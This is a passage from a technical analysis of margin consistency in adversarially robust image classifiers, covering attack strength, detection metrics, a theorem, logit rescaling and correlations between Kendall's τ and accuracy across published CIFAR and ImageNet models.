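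That version targets one alternative class at a time, trying the most likely ones in turn. According to Croce and Hein, it almost always gives a lower robust accuracy than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It also takes less compute when there are many classes, since ordinary FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each step. Ngnawé and colleagues used ordinary FAB, so some of their margins could probably be tightened.

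### When the attack is too weak

An attack can only overestimate an input margin, and the effect on τ depends on how uneven the overestimates are. If FAB made every margin 20% too large, the order of the margins would not change, and neither would τ. But if four inputs have true input margins of 2, 4, 6 and 10 (in units of 1/255) and logit margins of 1, 2, 3 and 5, then τ = 1. If the attack misses the boundary nearest to the first input and returns 7 instead of 2, two of the six pairs become discordant and the measured τ drops to 0.33.

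Errors unrelated to the logit margin pull τ towards zero in this way, making a consistent model look less consistent than it is. Errors that grow with the logit margin are more dangerous because they can raise τ. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. On a correctly classified image, this gradient shrinks as the logit margin grows, until the computer rounds it to zero. An attack that relies on it can stall on the images with the largest logit margins and overestimate their distance from the boundary, which would make almost any model look margin-consistent.

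Croce and Hein give an extreme example of such a hidden gradient. They attacked a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss function and without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 90.2% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Dividing all the logits by a million, which changes no decision, lowered this to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB, which uses differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, gave 0.3% with no adjustment.

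FAB also fails in some cases. In Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB with 100 restarts gave the lowest robust accuracy of all the attacks in 17 of 30 combinations of model and ε. Its robust accuracy was higher than the best attack's by 1.25 points on average, but by 17.1 points in the worst case.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any of the attacks. No attack scored 100%, which would have required matching the smallest perturbation on every image. The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 was a version of PGD from AutoAttack, at 97.6%, and FAB was not among the top five on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The cap allows FAB fewer steps than PGD, because a FAB step takes three passes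 and a PGD step takes two, so FAB may do better with more computation.

An attack's results also depend on its implementation. Cinà and colleagues found that one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD scored 97% on ImageNet in ℓ∞ with one library's code and 39.1% with the original code. The two implementations used different loss functions by default. A published τ is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the implementation and its settings.

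Two checks can often reveal a failing attack. First, an attack without a size limit should be able to change the decision on every image, so any image on which it fails points to a problem with the attack or its settings. Simply dropping those images from the calculation would bias τ. Second, the point that the attack reports should lie almost exactly on the boundary, where the two largest logits are equal and the logit margin is therefore zero. Ngnawé and colleagues list the logit margins of these points for 30 models. For 26 of the models, 99% of the points have a logit margin below a tenth of the model's detection threshold.

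The results for the other four models are less reassuring. For the transformer XCiT-M12, the 99th percentile is 1.64, compared with a detection threshold of 3.01, so the attack stopped well past the boundary on at least 1% of the images. This model also has one of the lower τ values, 0.71. Overestimated margins may partly explain this, but a WideResNet-28-10 with a similar excess has ordinary detection scores.

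The most direct way to check whether the attack was strong enough is to run a second attack, keep the smaller of the two distances for each image and compute τ again. If τ changes noticeably, the first attack was too weak. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD can be used as the second attack if one searches for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255, double or halve the budget until they have one success and one failure, then repeatedly halve the interval between them.

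### Scoring detection at one perturbation budget

Once both margins are known, one can compute τ and then score the logit margin as a detector at a given ε. The detector flags every input whose logit margin is at most a threshold λ. Ngnawé and colleagues scored it in three ways.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well the detector works across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of vulnerable inputs that the detector catches against the share of safe inputs that it wrongly flags. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable input has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen safe one. Perfect detection gives 100% and random guessing gives 50%.

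The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable inputs that the detector flags. The AUPR is in effect the average precision as λ rises and recall goes from 0 to 100%.

FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable inputs. It is the most practical of these scores because it fixes the share of vulnerable inputs the operator will accept missing and measures the false alarms that result. A detector that guesses at random would have an FPR@95 of 95%.

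In an example with four inputs at ε = 4/255, A and B are vulnerable, with logit margins of 1 and 3, and C and D are safe, with logit margins of 2 and 5. Of the four pairs with one vulnerable and one safe input, only B and C are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 75%. As λ rises, the detector flags A, then C, then B. Precision is 1 when it flags A and 2/3 when it flags B, so the AUPR is about 83%. Flagging at least 95% of the vulnerable inputs means flagging both, which requires λ = 3. This also flags C, one of the two safe inputs, so the FPR@95 is 50%.

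The AUROC and τ both depend on the share of input pairs that the logit margin puts in the right order, but the AUROC counts only pairs with one vulnerable and one safe input at ε. These pairs are easier to order on average, because many of them combine a very fragile input with a very robust one. A ResNet-18 trained with Addepalli and colleagues' 2021 method has τ = 0.82, so 91% of all its pairs are in the right order, and its AUROC at 8/255 is 97.9%. Its clean and robust accuracies imply that between 29% and 49% of inputs are vulnerable, so only about 85% of the pairs on the same side of ε are in the right order. The logit margin is thus better at separating vulnerable from safe inputs than at ranking inputs within either group.

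The AUPR is awkward for comparing models because it depends on the share of inputs that are vulnerable. A random detector's precision equals that share, so its AUPR is not always 0.5, the value Ngnawé and colleagues give. For the same quality of detection, the AUPR is higher for a less robust model, or for the same model at a larger ε, because more inputs are vulnerable. For Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18, Ngnawé and colleagues report that the AUROC falls from 0.99 at ε = 2/255 to 0.97 at 16/255, while the AUPR rises from 0.97 to 0.99. The AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend directly on the share of vulnerable inputs, so they are better for comparisons.

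### Theorem 1

Ngnawé and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that margin consistency is equivalent to perfect separation. Perfect separation means that for every ε and every finite set of inputs, some threshold λ flags exactly the vulnerable ones.

To see why consistency gives perfect separation, suppose ε is 8/255 and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have input margins of 3/255 and 9/255. A margin-consistent model gives x₁ the smaller logit margin, say 1 compared with 4 for x₂. Setting λ to 1 then flags x₁ but not x₂. In a larger set, the right λ is the logit margin of the vulnerable input farthest from the boundary. By consistency, every other vulnerable input has a logit margin no larger than λ, and every safe input has a logit margin larger than λ. If no input is vulnerable, λ = 0 works because logit margins are positive.

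For the converse, suppose the same two inputs have logit margins in the wrong order, 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. At ε = 8/255, x₁ is vulnerable and x₂ is safe. Flagging x₁ requires a λ of at least 4, which also flags x₂. Likewise, any inconsistent pair has some ε at which no threshold works, so a model with a perfect threshold at every ε can't contain such a pair.

The proof omits the case where two inputs have exactly the same input margin but different logit margins. Such a pair violates the definition of consistency, but it does not interfere with separation because every ε puts both inputs on the same side. Perfect separation therefore implies consistency only if we exclude such ties. Exact ties should be rare in a test set with finely measured distances, so this hardly matters in practice.

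A larger limitation is that the theorem covers only τ = 1, which no model in the study reaches. It gives no error rate for a model with τ = 0.75, and counting pairs gives only a weak guarantee. An eighth of all pairs are discordant at that τ. If half the inputs are vulnerable, about half of all pairs contain one vulnerable and one non-vulnerable input. In the worst case, all the discordant pairs are in this group and make up a quarter of it. The AUROC is therefore at least 75%, which would be mediocre for a detector. Real models do much better than this worst case, but only measurement can show it.

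### What the measurements found

The ranges below come from Ngnawé and colleagues, who used 10,000 test images per model for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Their two weakly consistent models are in a separate row.

| Dataset and ε | Models | τ | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0% to 97.9% | 13.3% to 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 67.5% and 83.3% | 82.6% and 83.4% |
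| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4% to 98.0% | 12.4% to 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 95.6% to 99.0% | 5.5% to 21.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91.0% to 96.3% | 24.9% to 36.5% |

For most of these models, the logit margin detects vulnerable inputs well but imperfectly. On the CIFAR datasets in ℓ∞, catching 95% of vulnerable inputs means wrongly flagging between one in eight and one in three safe ones. The ImageNet results are somewhat worse and come from fewer images.

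The two exceptions are WideResNets whose training directly enlarges the input margin. At this detection rate, their logit margins are little better than guessing, flagging only about 12 fewer safe inputs in every hundred. The second model has a much higher AUROC than the first, 83.3% against 67.5%, but almost the same FPR@95. Its logit margin is low enough to identify many vulnerable inputs easily, but so high for the rest that a threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable inputs also flags most of the safe ones. A pseudo-margin learned from the same features works better for both models.

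Even among the consistent models, τ only roughly predicts detection performance. Four CIFAR-10 models have τ = 0.74 after rounding, but their FPR@95 values are 17.6%, 19.1%, 24.1% and 30.9%. Anyone planning to use the logit margin at a particular ε should therefore measure FPR@95 at that ε as well as τ.

### The equidistance assumption

Using the logit margin in place of the feature-space margin assumes that all the weight vectors are equally far apart. If two classes have similar weight vectors, a small difference between their logits can correspond to a large distance in feature space, and the logit margin makes the input look more fragile than it is. To test how much this matters, Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact feature-space margin, which divides each logit difference by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, in 13 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100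 models. The largest change in τ was from 0.28 to 0.32, in the less consistent of the two exceptions, and τ never changed by more than 0.01 among the CIFAR-100 models. Unequal distances between weight vectors therefore can't explain the low τ of the exceptions, so the distortion must arise earlier, in the map from pixels to features.

Ngnawé and colleagues say that using the exact margin instead of the logit margin has a negligible effect on their results. This is fair for τ, and for FPR@95 on CIFAR-100, which changed by less than a percentage point. But on CIFAR-10, the exact margin lowered FPR@95 by about 3 points in several models and by 5.2 points in one trained with TRADES, from 30.9% to 25.7%. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer the logit margin because finding the minimum over all classes takes longer, which adds up over many inputs. However, the distances between weight vectors are fixed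 after training, so they can be computed once and stored. With ten classes, the exact margin then takes only nine subtractions and nine divisions per image, which is worth doing to reduce false alarms.

### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 attacked inputs

If the logit margin separates vulnerable from safe inputs well, one can attack a small sample to find the threshold and apply it to everything else. Ngnawé and colleagues' Algorithm 1 uses this to estimate robust accuracy on a large labelled test set:

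1. Draw a random subset, for example 500 of 10,000 inputs.
2. Estimate the input margins on the subset with FAB and mark each input as vulnerable or safe at ε.
3. Consider the logit-margin thresholds that catch at least 80% of the subset's vulnerable inputs, and choose the λ that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy.
4. Over the whole test set, report the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a logit margin above λ.

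The same threshold can be used to estimate the share of vulnerable inputs without the labels. With subsets of 500 inputs, the estimate differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points for the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 models and 0.8 to 2.0 points for the CIFAR-100 models. For the two exceptions, the errors were 14.7 and 11.1 points.

A simpler method would be to run AutoAttack on the 500 inputs and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. Sampling theory predicts an average error of about 1.7 points for the CIFAR-10 models and 1.6 points for the CIFAR-100 models. Algorithm 1 averages 1.5 and 1.3 points over the consistent models, so the logit margins of the other 9,500 inputs add only a little precision. The simpler method would be far more accurate for the two exceptions, because it does not depend on margin consistency. Algorithm 1's large errors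 on those two models probably come from the requirement to catch at least 80% of the vulnerable inputs, which forces λ so high that many safe inputs are excluded too.

Algorithm 1 is therefore more useful for testing the threshold than for saving computation. If its estimate is far from a direct measurement, the logit margin is not fit for detection in that model. Measuring τ does not require the full test set, because Ngnawé and colleagues found that τ varied little with the size of the subset.

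### Differences between classes

Robust models usually protect some classes better than others. In a strongly consistent CIFAR-10 model, Ngnawé and colleagues found that classes with smaller input margins also had smaller logit margins, and τ was high within every class. In the less consistent of the two exceptions, τ varied widely between classes.

A single τ for the whole test set can hide such differences, because it combines the order within classes with the order between them. Suppose that nearly all cats lie close to the boundary and have small logit margins, while nearly all ships lie far from it and have large ones. Almost every pair of a cat and a ship is then concordant. This raises the overall τ even if the logit margin can't be used to tell which cats are the most fragile, in which case an operator who relied on the overall τ would have a detector that mostly identifies cats.

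Computing τ separately for each class shows this, and CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, enough for a usable estimate. In deployment the correct class is unknown, so it makes sense to group the images by predicted class instead. It also makes sense to compute FPR@95 for each group, using the single threshold that the operator will use. A threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable inputs overall may catch nearly all of them in one class and far fewer in another.

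## Whether margin consistency can be independent of accuracy in principle

"Independent of accuracy" can mean three things. Logical independence means that a classifier can have any value of τ at any possible combination of clean and robust accuracy. A proof is enough to establish this. Statistical independence means that, among the models people actually train, knowing a model's accuracy doesn't help predict its τ. Testing this requires a sample of models, and the result may differ for another sample. Causal independence means that a change in training that raises accuracy doesn't change τ, and vice versa. Only an experiment on training can show this.

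Research on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, includes such an experiment. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) changed how the gradient updates a network's weights and trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10's labels. The network was as accurate as one trained the ordinary way, but less overconfident. This is good evidence that calibration can change without a change in accuracy, at least in this setting.

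Logical independence does not imply statistical or causal independence. For example, a person's height does not determine their weight, but taller people still tend to be heavier. A statistical association also does not imply a causal effect, since more training data might raise both accuracy and τ without either affecting the other. Ngnawé and colleagues base their claim about robust accuracy on plots of trained models, so it concerns statistical independence.

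### Changing the labels

Neither margin uses the correct class, so one can change the labels of a test set, and with them the accuracy, without changing τ.

Suppose that 40% of the test images are vulnerable. If every image's label is the class that the model predicts, clean accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is 60%. If every label is some other class, both accuracies are zero. If 80% of the labels match the predictions, clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the correctly classified images are vulnerable. τ is the same in all three cases because the network and the images are the same.

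This argument depends on the definition of the logit margin. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also defines it from the predicted class. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) instead subtracts the largest other logit from that of the correct class, so misclassified images have negative margins and the share of positive margins equals the clean accuracy. In the earlier example of four inputs with logit margins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 and τ = 1, suppose the model misclassifies the last input and the correct class comes second. The label-based margin of that input is then −5, and τ drops to 0. Computing τ only on correctly classified images also makes it depend on the labels, because they determine which images are included.

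A weakness of the argument is that most of the new labels would be absurd, and nobody would train or test a model on them. Keeping the real labels and changing the network gives a stronger argument.

### Rescaling the logits

Let s be a function that gives every possible image x a positive number s(x), and multiply all of the network's logits at x by s(x). The largest logit is still the largest, so the decision is the same on every image, including every perturbed one. The decision boundary therefore stays where it was, as do all input margins, the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy at every ε. But the logit margin becomes

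d_out′(x) = s(x) · d_out(x)

and its order across images can change completely:

| Input | Input margin | Logit margin | s(x) | New logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| τ | | 1 | | −1 |

The change turns all six pairs from concordant to discordant. At ε = 8/255, D is the only safe input, but it now has the smallest logit margin, so any threshold that flags a vulnerable input also flags D.

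The same method works for a whole test set. To give an image a new logit margin t, we set s(x) = t / d_out(x), which is possible unless its two largest logits are equal. We can therefore put the images in any order by logit margin, and so obtain any value of τ that is possible for that number of images, without changing either accuracy. The function s can be continuous, because the test set fixes its value at only a finite number of points. Ngnawé and colleagues don't give this argument, but it follows directly from their definitions and proves that margin consistency is logically independent of accuracy.

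Their own results contain a practical example. In the less consistent of their two exceptions, τ is 0.28 for the logit margin and 0.57 for the learned pseudo-margin. Setting s(x) to the pseudo-margin divided by the logit margin would make the new logit margin equal to the pseudo-margin. This would double τ while leaving clean accuracy at 84.36% and robust accuracy at 41.44%.

### How rescaling can mislead an attack

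Rescaling the logits can change measured robustness even though it leaves true robustness unchanged. Suppose that an attacker moves an image along a line, and that the gap between the two largest logits is 1 − t after a distance t. The decision changes at t = 1. Multiplying the logits by s = e³ᵗ changes the gap to (1 − t)e³ᵗ, which still reaches zero only at t = 1 but is growing at a rate of 2 at t = 0. An attack that follows the gradient to shrink the gap will therefore start by moving away from the boundary. FAB would also start in the wrong direction, because its straight-line estimate of the gap reaches zero at t = −0.5. FAB is immune to rescaling only when the factor is the same for every image.

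Some losses avoid the problem. The difference of logits ratio, which one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD uses, is in the notation of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025)

−(f_y − max over k ≠ y of f_k) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The factor s(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels at every x, so the loss and its gradient are the same as for the original network.

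A network whose logit scale varies strongly between images may have a low τ and also resist weak attacks, which would make it look more robust than it is. Enough such networks in a sample would produce a negative correlation between τ and measured robust accuracy, even if τ were independent of true robust accuracy.

### Why trained models could still show an association

Nobody chooses s(x) freely when training a network. One constraint is how quickly the logits can change. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that if no logit changes by more than a certain amount between two inputs, the margin can fall by at most twice that amount. The proof uses the correct class but works equally well for the predicted one. At the nearest point on the decision boundary, the margin has fallen to zero. If each logit changes by at most L per unit of distance, it follows that

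d_out(x) ≤ 2L · d_in(x)

A large logit margin is then possible only far from the boundary. Suppose 2L = 0.5, with distances in units of 1/255. The original logit margins in the table are exactly at this limit, and the new ones exceed it for A, B and C. But dividing the new margins by ten gives 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, all within the limit, and leaves τ at −1. Ngnawé and colleagues also point out that a bound of this kind does not imply margin consistency.

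The loss probably explains the rest. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises relative to the others, so training increases logit margins. If smoothness stops this growth, many logit margins will end up near the limit, where they are proportional to the input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that margin consistency arises when the map from pixels to features preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. To support this, they found that an image's input margin correlates with the distance its features move when the attack takes it to the boundary, and that this distance correlates with the logit margin.

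Training choices that affect smoothness also affect accuracy. The weight of the robustness term in TRADES affects both, so it could easily change τ as well. The length of training might also matter. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that training far beyond zero training error pulls the features of each class towards a single point (neural collapse), which might destroy margin consistency. An association between τ and accuracy is therefore quite plausible, but we can't tell from these mechanisms whether it would be positive or negative.

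### Measures that depend on accuracy by construction

For some related measures, independence is impossible from the start. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and the AUPR rises with the share of vulnerable inputs. Two models from Ngnawé and colleagues' results show how large this second effect can be:

| | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (Rice and colleagues, 2020) | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (Cui and colleagues, 2023) |
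|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.83% | 92.16% |
| Robust accuracy | 18.95% | 67.73% |
| Share of vulnerable inputs (from the accuracies) | 35% to 81% | 24% to 32% |
| AUROC | 96.61% | 96.87% |
| FPR@95 | 18.14% | 17.90% |
| AUPR | 99.05% | 94.42% |

The two models have almost the same AUROC and FPR@95, so the logit margin separates vulnerable from safe inputs about equally well in both. The much less robust model has the higher AUPR because it has fewer safe inputs to flag by mistake. For example, if 80% of its inputs are vulnerable, compared with 30% for the other model, then at the threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable inputs, about 95% of the flagged inputs are vulnerable in the less robust model and only 69% in the other.

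The choice of measure can reverse the apparent answer. Across the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy has a correlation of −0.46 with the AUPR and +0.60 with the AUROC. Neither figure is in the paper, but both can be calculated from its table. Anyone who tested independence with the AUPR would conclude that detection gets worse as models become more robust, but much of the decline occurs because more robust models have fewer vulnerable inputs to detect.

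### The same problem in failure detection and calibration

Failure detection uses a confidence score to find a classifier's wrong answers, and researchers have long debated how to separate the quality of the score from the accuracy of the classifier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes three hypothetical classifiers that give identical confidence scores but make different mistakes. AUROC tests the scores against each classifier's own mistakes, and the least accurate classifier has the highest AUROC because its additional mistakes are easy to detect.

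The same is true of vulnerability detection, since each model determines which inputs are vulnerable. If a model places many inputs almost on its decision boundary, they are easy to tell from the safe ones, so its AUROC may be high partly because the model is fragile. Kendall's τ is less affected because it has no cut-off at ε, but it still depends on how the input margins are distributed. If two models have equally noisy logit margins, the one whose input margins are more spread out will have the higher τ.

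Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, respond to a similar construction, in which a model's least confident correct answers become wrong but keep their confidence scores, so the AUROC can rise as accuracy falls. They object that a real model's confidence would be unlikely to stay the same when its prediction changed, and that none of the models they tested behaved this way. This is a fair objection to using constructed models, including those with rescaled logits, as evidence about trained ones.

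Another approach is to correct the score for accuracy. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate on the answers that remain after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over all cut-offs, so it depends on both accuracy and ranking quality. A variant called E-AURC subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues write that this effectively removes accuracy from the measure, but Galil and colleagues give a convincing counterexample. They consider two models that have no ranking ability because each gives every answer the same confidence. With accuracies of 20% and 80%, the models have E-AURC values of 0.318 and 0.178. Lower is better, so the more accurate model still scores better.

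The two papers also recommend different measures. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the AURC because an operator wants few undetected errors, whether that comes from a more accurate classifier or from a score that detects errors better. One method they tested, ConfidNet, had a better AUROC than a simple baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the baseline was more accurate and had the better AURC on both. Galil and colleagues favour the AUROC when models differ in accuracy. A measure that includes accuracy, such as the AURC, makes sense for choosing a model, but it can't be used to test for independence from accuracy.

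Calibration offers a close parallel to the logical independence of τ. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) notes that a two-class model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can also rank its answers perfectly while its stated probabilities are far off.

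Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides all logits by one constant. Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved the ranking of answers by confidence as well. It can change this ranking because softmax confidence, the probability that a model gives its predicted class, depends on all the logits. For example, in a ten-class problem, one image might have one logit of 2 and nine of 0, while another has a largest logit of 1, a second-largest of 0 and the rest far below. Their confidences are 45% and 73%. Tripling all the logits raises these to 98% and 95%, which reverses their order. The logit margins go from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3, so their order stays the same. Temperature scaling can therefore change τ when the score is softmax confidence, but not when it is the logit margin.

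Galil and colleagues also found almost no correlation between calibration error and accuracy across 523 ImageNet classifiers. Within most families of similar architectures, however, the correlation was strong, and its direction varied between families. As models became larger and more accurate, calibration got worse in the DLA family and improved in the XCiT family. Ngnawé and colleagues' plots also combine several architectures, including XCiTs, so a flat overall pattern could hide opposite trends within families.

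## Testing published models for a correlation

Ngnawé and colleagues write that the level of margin consistency "does not depend on the robust accuracy". They support this with two scatter plots but no statistic, and they make no such claim about clean accuracy. Their tables list τ and both accuracies for 47 models, which is enough for a first test of whether τ correlates with either accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 plot is hard to judge by eye because 17 of the 19 models have τ values between 0.68 and 0.82, about a quarter of the full range of 0.28 to 0.82. Any slope among those 17 would look nearly flat.

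The tables show that accuracy does not determine τ. The less consistent exception has a τ of 0.28, but a ResNet-18 with almost the same clean accuracy has a τ of 0.74, as does another with almost the same robust accuracy. τ could still tend to rise or fall with accuracy, and detecting such a tendency requires a statistic.

### Calculating the correlation and its interval

Pearson's r measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. If x is a model's accuracy, y is its τ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

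r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the variance in τ explained by a linear fit on accuracy. With few models, r can be far from zero by chance, so it should be reported with a 95% confidence interval. The usual method is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert both ends back to correlations. If the models were a random sample and the two quantities were roughly normal, such intervals would contain the true correlation 95% of the time.

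The ImageNet models are few enough to show every step. The labels in brackets are those of Ngnawé and colleagues.

| Model | τ | Clean accuracy | τ minus average | Accuracy minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S with convolutional stem (SSI0) | 0.63 | 72.56% | −0.10 | +11.02 | −1.102 |
| ResNet-50 (ENI0) | 0.73 | 62.56% | 0.00 | +1.02 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-50 (SAI1) | 0.74 | 64.02% | +0.01 | +2.48 | +0.025 |
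| ResNet-18 (SAI0) | 0.77 | 52.92% | +0.04 | −8.62 | −0.345 |
| ResNet-50 (WOI0) | 0.78 | 55.62% | +0.05 | −5.92 | −0.296 |

The products add up to −1.718, and the squared differences add up to 0.0142 for τ and 237.98 for accuracy, so r = −1.718/√(0.0142 × 237.98) = −0.93. Fisher's transformation of the unrounded r gives z = −1.693. With five models, the 95% margin of error for z is 1.96/√2 = 1.386, so the 95% interval is −3.079 to −0.307 for z and −0.996 to −0.30 for r.

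The table below shows the same calculation for all four groups of models. These correlations are not in the paper but are calculated here from its tables, which round τ to two decimals. The rounding hardly matters, because differences between models are about ten times larger than the rounding error. The last two columns give Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's r calculated on the models' ranks, so a single extreme value has less influence.

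| Models | Number | r of τ and clean accuracy | r of τ and robust accuracy | Rank correlation, clean | Rank correlation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 19 | −0.17 (−0.58 to 0.31) | +0.09 (−0.38 to 0.52) | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | +0.14 (−0.44 to 0.64) | 0.00 (−0.55 to 0.55) | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | +0.25 (−0.45 to 0.76) | +0.38 (−0.32 to 0.82) | +0.25 | +0.46 |
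| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | −0.93 (−0.996 to −0.30) | −0.96 (−0.997 to −0.48) | −0.80 | −0.80 |

All six CIFAR intervals include zero, so these data show no association between τ and either measure of accuracy on CIFAR. But the intervals are wide. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, clean accuracy could explain anywhere from none to about a third of the variance in τ (0.58² = 0.34).

For CIFAR-100, the correlation between robust accuracy and τ is 0.00 by Pearson's r and −0.25 by rank. The least robust model (18.95%) and the two most robust ones (about 39%) all have a τ of 0.83. These extremes largely determine the slope of a straight line but have less effect on the rank correlation. With 13 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

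### How much depends on the two exceptions

The weak negative correlation between τ and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from one model. The exception with a τ of 0.43 also has the highest clean accuracy of all 19, at 93.69%. Leaving out one or both exceptions gives these values of r:

| CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ | Number | τ and clean accuracy | τ and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
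| Without the exception with τ = 0.28 | 18 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Without the exception with τ = 0.43 | 18 | +0.05 | +0.29 |
| Without either | 17 | −0.05 | +0.17 |

All of these intervals include zero, but the sign of the correlation depends on which models are included. Both exceptions are real models with unusual training, so a claim about robust classifiers in general should cover them, but someone choosing among conventionally trained models can reasonably leave them out.

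For the remaining 17 models, the interval for clean accuracy is −0.52 to 0.44. At the ends of this interval, ten more points of clean accuracy would correspond to a τ only about 0.04 lower or 0.03 higher. That difference is small in practice, since models with the same τ can differ widely in FPR@95. So for these models, clean accuracy is of little use for predicting how well the logit margin will work.

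Robust accuracy correlates more strongly with detection quality at a fixed ε than with τ. Among the same 17 models, its correlation with τ is only +0.17, but its correlation with AUROC is +0.60, with an interval (0.16 to 0.84) that excludes zero. Its correlation with FPR@95 is −0.46 (−0.77 to 0.03), so the more robust models also tend to have fewer false alarms. This does not contradict the result for τ, since only AUROC and FPR@95 depend on which inputs lie on each side of ε. But a flat plot of τ against robust accuracy can't establish that detection quality at 8/255 is unrelated to robustness.

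### Clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy

Since the two accuracies have a correlation of +0.87 across the CIFAR-10 models, their separate effects on τ could partly cancel. Partial correlation is a way to check. It estimates the correlation between τ and clean accuracy after removing the part of each that a straight line in robust accuracy predicts. With t for τ, c for clean accuracy and r for robust accuracy in the subscripts, the formula is

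(r_tc − r_tr · r_cr) / √( (1 − r_tr²)(1 − r_cr²) )

For the 19 models, the partial correlation is (−0.172 − 0.092 × 0.873) / √((1 − 0.092²)(1 − 0.873²)) = −0.52. Among CIFAR-10 models with the same robust accuracy, those with higher clean accuracy therefore tend to have a lower τ. The interval, now computed with √(n − 4), is −0.79 to −0.07, which excludes zero.

The partial correlation of −0.52 is the only sign of an association in the CIFAR data. Without the two exceptions, it weakens to −0.42, and its interval (−0.76 to 0.09) includes zero. It is −0.20 for the ℓ2 models and +0.31 for CIFAR-100. The two accuracies are so closely related that few models differ much in one but not in the other, and those few determine the result. The −0.52 is therefore weak evidence of an effect, but it is a good reason to test clean accuracy separately in a larger sample.

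### Models with the same architecture

All of these groups except the ℓ2 one include transformers, and all of them mix network sizes, training data and methods. Any of these differences could hide a relation between accuracy and τ or create one. Five of the CIFAR-10 models mostly avoid this problem, because Ngnawé and colleagues trained these ResNet-18s themselves in a single setup and changed only the loss function. Besides standard adversarial training and TRADES, they used MART, which gives more weight to misclassified training images, and two kinds of logit pairing, which penalise differences between the logits of paired images.

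| Loss function | τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 0.77 | 81.12% | 40.08% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.75 | 81.85% | 36.91% |
| TRADES | 0.74 | 80.72% | 42.23% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 0.72 | 80.38% | 40.21% |
| MART | 0.68 | 79.69% | 39.12% |

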